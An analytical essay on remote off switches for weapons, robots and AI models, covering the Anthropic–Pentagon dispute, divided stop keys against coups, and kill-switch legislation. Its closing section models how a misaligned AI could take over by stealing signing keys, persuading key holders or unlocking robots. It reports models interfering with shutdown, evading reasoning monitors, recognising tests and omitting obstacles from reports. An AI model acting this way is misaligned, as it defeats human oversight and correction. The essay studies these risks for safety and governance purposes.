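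The US government could withhold parts and data through its ordinary control over arms exports, without a hidden command in the aircraft. In a short war, this would do less damage than a kill switch. An enemy who could trigger a switch might ground every jet on the first morning, while an air force that had lost its supplies could fight for weeks. The difference would be much smaller in a war lasting a year, so Gizmodo's conclusion that the software dependence amounts to a kill switch fits a long war better than a short one.

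The doubts threatened sales even though nobody had disabled a jet. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review of Canada's purchase, and Portugal's defence minister expressed similar reservations, though Gizmodo notes that neither man mentioned a kill switch. Breaking Defense (2025) took the Pentagon's statement as a sign of real concern abroad about how the United States was managing the programme. Lost sales would also hurt the United States, which was counting on foreign orders to bring down the jet's costs, according to Fortune (2025).

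### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a US AI developer, concerned software that the government could run without the company's help. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control.

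Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February 2026 and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. When the company still refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed him to exclude it from certain military contracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts these events.

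The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. He argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during combat operations. At a later hearing, judges questioned the government's claim that the company had given itself an "operational veto" through a "remote kill switch", according to Courthouse News. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

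Anthropic answered that it had no such switch and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, the model does not change. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before it entered service. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

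In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had not rebutted this evidence and had retreated from the claim about a backdoor. She ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company had to challenge that decision separately in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that it lost by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

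The appeals court did not find that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and said the Pentagon would still be worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

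The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority did not require malice on the company's part. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required it. The evidence about refusals looks weaker in Lin's account. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that it did not object to Claude's use in an operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned.

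On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's order blocks the designation under the first law, but the Pentagon can use the second to exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

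### Limits built in before delivery

However the courts settle their disagreement, a supplier that cannot reach a robot or other machine after delivery may still have built limits into it. If a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, the model will refuse them even on a computer with no outside connection. Jamming can't remove such a limit, but the supplier also can't lift it in an emergency.

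Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyers warned that Claude might contain restrictions unknown to the Pentagon. Tests can find some of these. If a model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000, testers who try 5,000 requests at random have a 39% chance of seeing at least one refusal (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). They are much less likely to find a refusal that someone has designed to be triggered only by a rare phrase. But these limits apply to testing any company's model, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

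A buyer can reduce the danger by keeping a second supplier's model ready. It can also keep using an old model it has tested, much as an army can keep flying drones after their maker stops selling parts. Unlike the drones, the old model doesn't wear out, but it falls behind newer ones.

Anthropic insisted on two contract terms and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It did not switch anything off, so the case can't show how well a supplier's switch works in war. It does show that a government may treat even a contractual limit as a threat. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a company it relies on reserves control over lawful uses. Seventeen former national security officials argue in reply that companies will be reluctant to set any safeguards if the Pentagon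 can punish them for one it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Both concerns are reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed its own by buying from another vendor, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many. The wider exclusion makes more sense if the Pentagon fears that contractors will build Claude into systems it can't easily inspect. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the appeals court's reasoning might extend, for instance to a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill.

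### Musk and Tesla's "robot army"

The person who controls a supplier can change after the sale. On a call with investors in October 2025, Elon Musk argued for a pay package that would increase his share of the votes at Tesla. He said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" of Tesla's Optimus humanoids unless he had at least a strong influence over it, but he did not want so many votes that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane.

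Shareholders approved the package in November 2025. If Musk meets all its targets, which include delivering a million robots, his stake could rise from roughly 15% to about 25%. If every share votes and a simple majority decides whether he stays, removing him would take more than about 59% of the other votes when he holds 15% (50 ÷ 85), and more than about 67% when he holds 25% (50 ÷ 75).

Shareholders' votes can affect Tesla's robots only indirectly. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, and he can give orders to the engineers who send out updates. A warehouse owner who buys a hundred robots has no say in any of this. Musk did not say whether he wanted influence over robots that Tesla had already sold, and Tesla has too few in use to test how he would use that influence. Still, his remarks are unusual evidence that the head of a robot company sees control over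 its robots as a reason to seek control over the company.

### Reasons for a supplier to hold the switch

The most common argument for giving a supplier the off switch is that weapons can be stolen, but the owner could hold the switch instead. Zittrain, who proposed weapons that need renewal by satellite, wrote in Scientific American that owner control was the simplest arrangement. A supplier's switch becomes useful when the owner can't act, for example because its army has collapsed and its officers have fled with the codes.

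Arms sales also come with terms about who may use the weapons and for what purpose. If a buyer breaks the terms, the supplier can refuse further sales but can't easily stop the weapons it has already delivered. A switch would let the supplier enforce the terms at once. Some limits could also be built in before delivery. Zittrain mentions a proposal to give Syrian rebels anti-aircraft missiles that would work only in a certain area. A buyer knows about such a limit in advance and can plan for it, so it has much more to fear from a switch that the supplier can use at any time.

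The most serious reason for a supplier to hold the switch is that the client government may turn the machines on its own people, in which case it can't be trusted to disable them. But the supplier has to learn what is happening, confirm it and decide to act. If confirmation takes six hours and the decision another day, the supplier will be too late to stop the first massacre, though it might prevent a second. The supplier may also have reasons to keep the client in power. And a supplier that could have stopped a massacre but did nothing would bear some responsibility for it, which may be one reason supplier governments would rather not have the ability.

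### Sovereignty and deterrence

The sovereignty objection is that a state doesn't fully control its own defence if it needs another state's permission to use its weapons. Defenders of supplier control can reply that nearly every importer already depends on foreign parts, and that buyers accept this to get better weapons than they could build. This is a fair reply if losing the supplier's support disables the weapons slowly. A country with five months of spare parts can go to war against its supplier's wishes and look for other sources in the meantime, which it couldn't do if its weapons stopped within a minute.

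A foreign buyer also has less power over its supplier than the Pentagon has over Anthropic. Hegseth could threaten to force an American company to deliver, but Ukraine couldn't do that to SpaceX, and Belgium can't do it to Lockheed Martin.

Doubt about the supplier can weaken deterrence even if the supplier never intends to use its switch. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of repelling an invasion with its robots and a 30% chance without them. If the enemy believes there is a 40% chance that the supplier will switch them off, it will put the country's chance at

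0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

The enemy may now think an invasion is worth trying. It could also try to raise the 40% by threatening the supplier or offering it a deal, which may be easier than defeating the robots. An enemy that wrongly believes the switch exists will make the same calculation, so a false rumour can do some of the same harm. A supplier's denial will help only if the enemy believes it.

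### What buyers do after a supplier uses its switch

Buyers who fear an off switch can try to remove it, stock up on parts or buy from someone else. Zittrain expected many to buy elsewhere, although some would find only the United States willing to sell to them. The switch then most affects the customers with the fewest alternatives, while richer ones can avoid it by building their own machines.

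Each use of the switch also warns the supplier's other customers that their robots could be disabled. Suppose a company sells robots worth $500 million a year to each of 20 countries and disables one country's fleet. If only that country stops buying, the company loses 5% of its annual sales. If four others stop too, it loses $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total. A company that expects this will save the switch for extreme cases, so customers have little reason to fear it in an ordinary disagreement, and it is a poor way to enforce the ordinary terms of a sale.

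How other customers react to a shutdown depends on who loses the use of the machines. Most were probably reassured when suppliers disabled stolen tractors or blocked Russian terminals, since the targets were thieves or an invader. Disabling a paying customer's machines in wartime would worry them, whatever the reason. A supplier could promise never to do this, but the promise is hard to rely on if the supplier can send the command alone.

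## Dividing the off switch among several holders

Customers could trust a supplier more easily if it needed someone else's agreement before disabling their machines. The same requirement would make it easier to trust a president or general who commands armed robots. Forethought argues that soldiers' ability to refuse illegal orders has long limited what rulers can do. If robots loyal to one person replaced soldiers, that person could seize power without persuading anyone to join in.

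Suppose a coup needs twenty officers to obey, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 0.08% (0.7²⁰). A plotter who used obedient robots instead would not have to worry about refusals.

Real officers watch one another, though, and Forethought observes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail. It also counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so enough armed people have often gone along. Refusal is most dependable in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to institutions and expect their colleagues to be, so those countries have the most to lose by replacing soldiers with machines.

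### Four routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A stop command that several institutions must sign would help against some of these much more than others.

**Flawed command structure.** In one example, a head of state pushes for robots that obey him, and developers train them to follow both him and the law without deciding which takes priority. Dividing the off switch works well here because the robots are openly government property, so the law can require a stop circuit that other institutions can use against him. But he can also push for robots without the circuit, and might get them during a war.

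The head of an AI company could have his AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, and the army could eventually buy robots that pass every test but still obey him. Against this threat, the design of the off switch matters more than the number of people who hold it. The company head may not hold a key, so one honest general could stop the robots, provided the disloyal AI did not help design the stop circuit. Forethought wants a remote off switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on a neural network having learned to obey it.

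Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of the army's robots and take over others. Dividing the keys makes them harder to steal, but it doesn't help if the attacker can bypass the switch through a flaw in the robots' own software. Forethought fears that most military systems could share such flaws if one developer's AI had designed them all.

A company with automated factories could secretly build its own army of drones, and it would have no reason to fit them with an off switch that the government could use. Only measures taken before the drones are built can help, such as inspecting any factory that could quickly change from making general-purpose robots to weapons.

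### Dividing the power to give orders

Forethought also wants to ensure that no single person can direct enough robots for a coup. One option is to keep today's chain of command, with each junior officer controlling a small group of robots, so that a general could move a large force only through them. Another is to let a large force act as one only if several people approved its orders. Bigger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

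Keeping the junior officers means many people can still refuse an order, but it gives up some of the speed and savings that made robots attractive. Joint approval needs only a few people, but a determined president could quickly replace them with loyalists.

Forethought also recommends that developers train the robots to refuse illegal orders, and that independent groups test them in a wide range of situations. The army would buy from several suppliers, which would use AI from different developers. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection.

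Forethought acknowledges weaknesses in these ideas. In a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, so training a robot to obey the law may not settle whom it should obey, and people may not trust a machine to decide. Strict rules can also make the robots less useful, which gives a leader an excuse to drop the rules. Forethought replies that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have the means. That is plausible for a general who would have to dismantle a safeguard in front of colleagues, but less reassuring for a head of state in wartime, who could call its removal a military necessity.

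### Using the switch to seize power

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, and an off switch would be an excellent way to do that. Suppose a country has 40 robot units and a plotter commands six. The other 34 could ordinarily defeat him, but if he can shut them all down with one command, his six are the only units still working.

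The government has to stop six units to defeat this plotter, whereas he has to stop 34. A rule that requires more signatures for stop orders covering more units therefore hinders him more than it hinders the government. But if every robot in the army obeys a disloyal president, his opponents have to stop the whole fleet, which requires the most signatures, so the rule protects him.

### Who could hold a share

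Eight kinds of holder are worth comparing. The ratings below are rough judgements, and they would vary from country to country.

| Holder | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy | Exposure to coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Minutes | None, if he is the usurper | High, if elected | Low while he controls the guards |
| Military chain of command | Minutes or less | Low where the head of state appoints commanders | High in war, low in a political dispute | High, through dismissal |
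| Legislature | Days for a vote, minutes if a few members hold its key | High, unless his party controls it | High | High when members meet in one building |
| Court | Hours | High, if judges have secure posts | High on whether an order is lawful | High, because judges are few and easy to find |
| Independent agency | Hours to days | Depends on who can dismiss its head | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manufacturer | Minutes | Low if it needs government contracts, and it may be the usurper | Low | High, through orders and contracts |
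| Allied state | Hours to days | High, but it has its own interests | Low at home | Low for a usurper abroad |
| International body | Days or longer | High from one ruler, lower from its strongest members | Disputed | Mainly diplomatic pressure |

Aviation shows roughly how fast agencies can act. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th, the European regulator on the 12th and the US regulator on the 13th. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the US order came before anyone had established the cause. These responses were quick for agencies but would be far too slow against a coup that takes one night. If grounding the aircraft anywhere had required all three regulators to agree, it would have kept flying everywhere until the last one did.

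Courts face a different difficulty, which is that the government may reissue an order they have blocked. After an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a US court blocked the government's ban on deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt. A president might similarly reword and reissue an order to robots that a judge had blocked. The judge's veto would be stronger if the robots themselves refused any such order that lacked the judge's signature.

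Manufacturers can act quickly, but they have to obey governments. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A usurper who controlled the government could give a similar order to a maker of military robots.

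Adding holders also makes it easier for each one to leave the decision to someone else. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although they all had the authority to do so. He died ten days later. Each institution that holds part of a divided switch therefore needs a named person on duty who must answer yes or no within a fixed time.

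### A president, a court and a legislature disagree

Suppose the country with 40 robot units lets any two of the president, the supreme court and the legislature stop them. The president loses an election, calls the result an insurrection and sends his six units to occupy parliament, which they will reach in 40 minutes.

The legislature can't hold a vote in that time, but it has already given its key to its presiding officers. After ten minutes they sign an order to stop the six units. The president signs one to stop the other 34, whose commanders he calls rebels. Each order now needs the court's signature. If the judges take three hours, the president's robots will have been in parliament for more than two hours before the ruling. He can spend that time threatening the judges, and if they sign his order he will have the only working units in the country.

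A temporary freeze would relieve some of this pressure. Suppose each institution can stop a limited number of units for six hours on its own, but needs a second signature to repeat the order. If the limit is eight and the presiding officers freeze all six of the president's units, he can freeze eight of the others, which leaves 26 working units that he doesn't control. The court then has six hours to decide while parliament is still free.

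The limit matters more if the president starts with a larger force. If he commands 12 units and the other 28 are loyal to the constitution, each side's freeze has the following effect.

| Most units one institution can freeze | President's units still working | Loyal units still working |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

The best limit on how many units one institution can disable alone is roughly the largest number a plotter could move by surprise. A much higher limit mainly helps the plotter freeze loyal units. It also helps a foreign enemy who steals one institution's key just before attacking.

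None of this works if the president's party controls the legislature and its officers take his side. They won't freeze his units, and they can sign with him to stop all the loyal ones. Forethought describes how a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI might win elections, prosecute opponents and weaken every check on his power before he needed robots. He would then control all three keys. Giving one key to the leader of the opposition, or to judges whom the president didn't appoint, would make this harder.

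The country could also require robots to have authorization before they act. If armed units needed authorization from two institutions to enter the capital, the president's six units would stay in their barracks even if he jammed every stop command. But defenders outside the city would need the same authorization to enter it during a surprise attack. The rule would also depend on accurate navigation.

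### How often a stop is missing

The example assumes that the machines have a working stop. To find out how often that is true of AI systems in general, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and kept 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of them, about 80%, the AI was not stopped. In 340 of those cases, someone could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but didn't, because either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

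| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Overall, legal authority was missing four times as often as technology. But in cases of physical harm, technology was missing more often than legal authority. The same was true of systems that acted with little supervision, such as robots and self-driving cars, where technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in five.

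These machines may have had an off switch. In one case, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley hit a small child and then continued its patrol. Perez classifies the gap as technical because the means to detect such a hazard in real time didn't yet exist. Key holders in a distant office couldn't have prevented the collision either. Of the 51 technical gaps involving physical harm, 18 concern chatbots, mostly self-harm or harmful medical advice.

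The numbers also depend on difficult classifications. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents independently. Their codes for whether a stop had been feasible matched only about 60% of the time before Perez resolved the disagreements. Under the coding rules, harm from AI-generated content on platforms counted as a legal gap, which favoured the main finding. Perez had not planned the breakdown by type of harm and calls it exploratory. The database also probably misses many harms that someone quietly prevented.

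When a system was stopped, an institution usually did it. Of 241 stops, companies made 76, agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Built-in technical cut-offs made the other 32. This supports giving more than one kind of institution the power to stop a system, although few of these incidents involved anyone trying to prevent the stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other laws

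The main American proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would fill part of the legal gap for AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

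The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

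A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Congress would receive a report on the incident but have no vote.

The bill does little to divide power, because the president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them. To shut down an AI system that his opponents relied on, he would need only a secretary willing to declare that an incident had occurred. The appeals court might overturn the order, but perhaps not for weeks.

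The bill is also written for AI models and would apply to few robots. Its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously using AI, so it might cover a humanoid controlled by a very large model in a data centre, but a drone with its own small model would fall well below the cost threshold. The bill does not specify a safe state for a robot whose model has stopped.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll result does not establish who should control it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to fears inspired by science fiction.

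Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill by the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). According to Perez, the bill was still with a House subcommittee in early October, and Moran was its only cosponsor. Like the robot bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

California came closer to passing a law of this kind. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every copy derived from it that they controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Later laws in California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, such as a model deceiving them to escape their controls. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to stop a model.

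Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies around the world and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to press it. It divides responsibility for halting a system among the person overseeing it, the organization using it, its provider and a public authority. The act specifies whom each must inform, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A divided switch for robots would need to require that confirmation, or each holder might assume that another had checked. The act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

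### Sharing a switch with a rival state

Two rival states could in theory share a switch for their autonomous weapons, but they would struggle to find a rule that both accept. If a stop needs both signatures, each state can refuse to stop its own weapons, and the switch is useless in a war. If either signature is enough, each can disarm the other just before attacking. If a neutral third holder is added and any two of the three signatures are enough, a state could lose its defences because the third holder made a mistake or gave in to a threat.

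A weapons version of Buterin's scheme, in which the same three signatures work for every device, would disable both armies' weapons at once. But the state with more human soldiers or more old-fashioned artillery would gain from that, so the other would have good reason not to join. Either state could also secretly build weapons without the switch and wait for everyone else's to stop.

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises similar questions about an international off switch for AI development. It asks whether the world would need a new institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency to run one, how to protect it from hackers, and how far AI could spread before a switch became infeasible. Spread looks like a worse problem for small drones, which someone can assemble in a workshop, than for AI models that need a large data centre.

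Allies have more reason to share control. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for joint decisions about AI. In that agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. No lock on the bomb enforced this promise. Two allies could add a lock to robots they operate together, but each would then depend on the other in a crisis.

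Rivals could more easily agree on limits that each applies to its own weapons and lets the other check. Inspectors can count launchers, measure how long a drone's battery lasts and test whether a weapon goes inert after a set time. They can also pick drones at random and watch the owner stop them. This shows that a working stop exists without giving a rival the key, but it doesn't show that the owner would use the stop.

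Software is harder to check. Forethought recommends recording a digital fingerprint of an AI model, a short number computed from its contents, so that people can tell whether anyone has altered it. Two states could exchange fingerprints of the software they had agreed to allow in their weapons. Inspectors would have to read a drone's memory directly, because altered software could report the expected fingerprint. They could check a random sample, as with modified chips. Checking 300 drones would give them a 95% chance of catching forbidden software that ran on 1% of a large fleet.

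A matching fingerprint proves only that the drone carries the declared software on the day of the inspection. An update could remove an agreed requirement that a person approve each strike an hour after the inspectors leave. A ban on processors powerful enough to choose targets would take longer to get around, since the owner would have to refit thousands of drones, perhaps before the inspectors' next visit.

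## Would the mechanisms hold against a misaligned AI?

Inspectors can check the fingerprint of a drone's software to confirm that nobody has altered it. This check offers little protection if the declared software is itself a misaligned AI, which might try to take power from everyone, including the government that deployed it.

Disable mechanisms would stop a misaligned AI from taking over only if four conditions hold: the takeover requires robots or weapons; those machines carry a working mechanism; the AI can't remove the mechanism, forge permission to operate, or win over the key holders; and people notice what is happening in time and act. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, all four hold about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% is an invented figure, and some conditions look much less likely to hold than others.

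### Whether a takeover needs machines

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone. The AI first covers the countryside with factories and solar panels, then releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. Drones only hunt down the survivors, according to the passage quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), so grounding every drone would have saved few people.

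However, robots may matter more for keeping control than for taking it. The AI in that story could survive killing people because it already had machines to do their work. Without those machines, its power stations would have stopped soon after the staff died.

An AI could also rely on people for a long time. *The industrial explosion*, a note from Forethought, predicts that AI-directed human workers will come before fully automated factories, and argues that they could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If people willingly follow an AI's instructions, or don't know whose instructions they are following, remote-disable mechanisms for robots would not stop their work.

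Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's essay, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method of killing people than any we can describe in advance. This argument is hard to refute or plan for. Disable mechanisms make the most sense against an AI that is dangerous but not far beyond human ability, and that still needs machines it doesn't control.

### Captured weapons and AI-run factories

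An AI could get those machines in two ways. It could take over weapons that an army has already deployed, such as the two hundred quadcopters, or people could put it in charge of factories and let it build robots. Mechanisms that help in one case often do little in the other.

| Mechanism | Weapons already deployed | Robots from AI-run factories |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Works if the receiver is separate from the AI's computer and nobody jams it | Missing, unless people outside the factory install it |
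| Expiring licence | Stops the weapons unless the AI obtains renewals | Affects only locked chips that the factory has to buy |
| Divided keys | Make it harder for the AI to obtain renewals | No effect on machines without locks |
| Denial of parts | No effect for months | Slows growth until the factories make their own parts |

Many deployed machines have no lock for an AI to defeat. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), the world's factories made about 16 million drones in 2025. Makers of the small attack drones used in Ukraine started in workshops and grew to produce more than two million a year. A government would struggle to enforce a rule about stop circuits in such workshops.

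An AI that runs a robot factory can omit the remote-disable mechanism, as can a company that secretly builds its own army. It can also install the mechanism and keep control of it. A country that puts these mechanisms in its own robots also gains no control over robots built elsewhere. In his reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo argues that even if French power and computer networks could withstand hacking, France would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

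### Breaking into the network that holds the keys

To forge a licence, an AI would probably try to steal the signing key or take over an account that can use it, rather than attack the mathematics of digital signatures. Human attackers have done the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out such intrusions.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. The length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than the eight months estimated in November 2025. Two newer models exceeded the 4.7-month trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. But that network was small and undefended,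 and the attack began after the intruder had gained a foothold.

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The models started without a login and had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

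GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a faster run. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, so a misaligned AI with a modest budget could try to breach every contractor and depot with access to a signing key.

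The test conditions also made the intrusion easier. Help Net Security reports that no security team, human or AI, responded to it. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an unintended shortcut. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

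AISI nevertheless calls its findings a lower bound on what the two models can do. This is fair for the network it tested, since a larger budget or better tools might have made the attacks faster. But it doesn't follow that the models would have succeeded against people who were watching for them.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its scripts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, the newer model also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

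A signing key on an ordinary office network therefore looks unsafe against the best current models. A key on a device without a network connection should be much safer, although none of these tests included an attempt to steal one or to defeat a drone's stop circuit. That circuit has to withstand whatever AI systems appear during the drone's working life. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years, though AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction.

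### Removing the lock or persuading the holders

An AI that controls a humanoid robot could use it to unlock other robots by replacing their motor drivers, which a drone's targeting software couldn't do. If the AI started with one unlocked humanoid in a warehouse full of locked ones, and each unlocked robot could free another every hour, the number of unlocked robots would double hourly and pass 10,000 within 14 hours. The AI would also need 10,000 sets of unlocked drivers, so controlling spare parts might protect the locks better than strengthening their casings.

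An AI could obtain a valid signature by persuading key holders to sign, without stealing any keys. Requiring three of five signatures works well against an attacker who can rarely compromise a holder. But if an AI has a 60% chance of persuading each holder, independently of the others, it gets at least three signatures 68% of the time. The requirement would then be less secure than a single key holder, whom the AI would persuade 60% of the time. Requiring three of five signatures helps only if each holder is more likely than not to resist.

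Requiring all five signatures would reduce the AI's chance to about 8%. But an argument that convinced one holder might also convince the others, in which case the chance would be higher.

### Noticing in time

In tests, AI models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. People have also noticed misbehaviour and responded. For example, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

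A misaligned AI may become harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These findings make a clean test result less reassuring, though they don't establish that the model has hidden goals. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. According to Infobae, OpenAI has built a central system, Control Room, that watches its models' tasks and can stop them.

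People would easily notice a large robot build-up. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. But people might welcome the factories. In *AI 2027*, the AI's developer and the US government have already decided that the AI is trustworthy, and its later successes seem to confirm this. Key holders who shared that view would keep renewing the robots' licences.

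### The exchange over *AI 2027*

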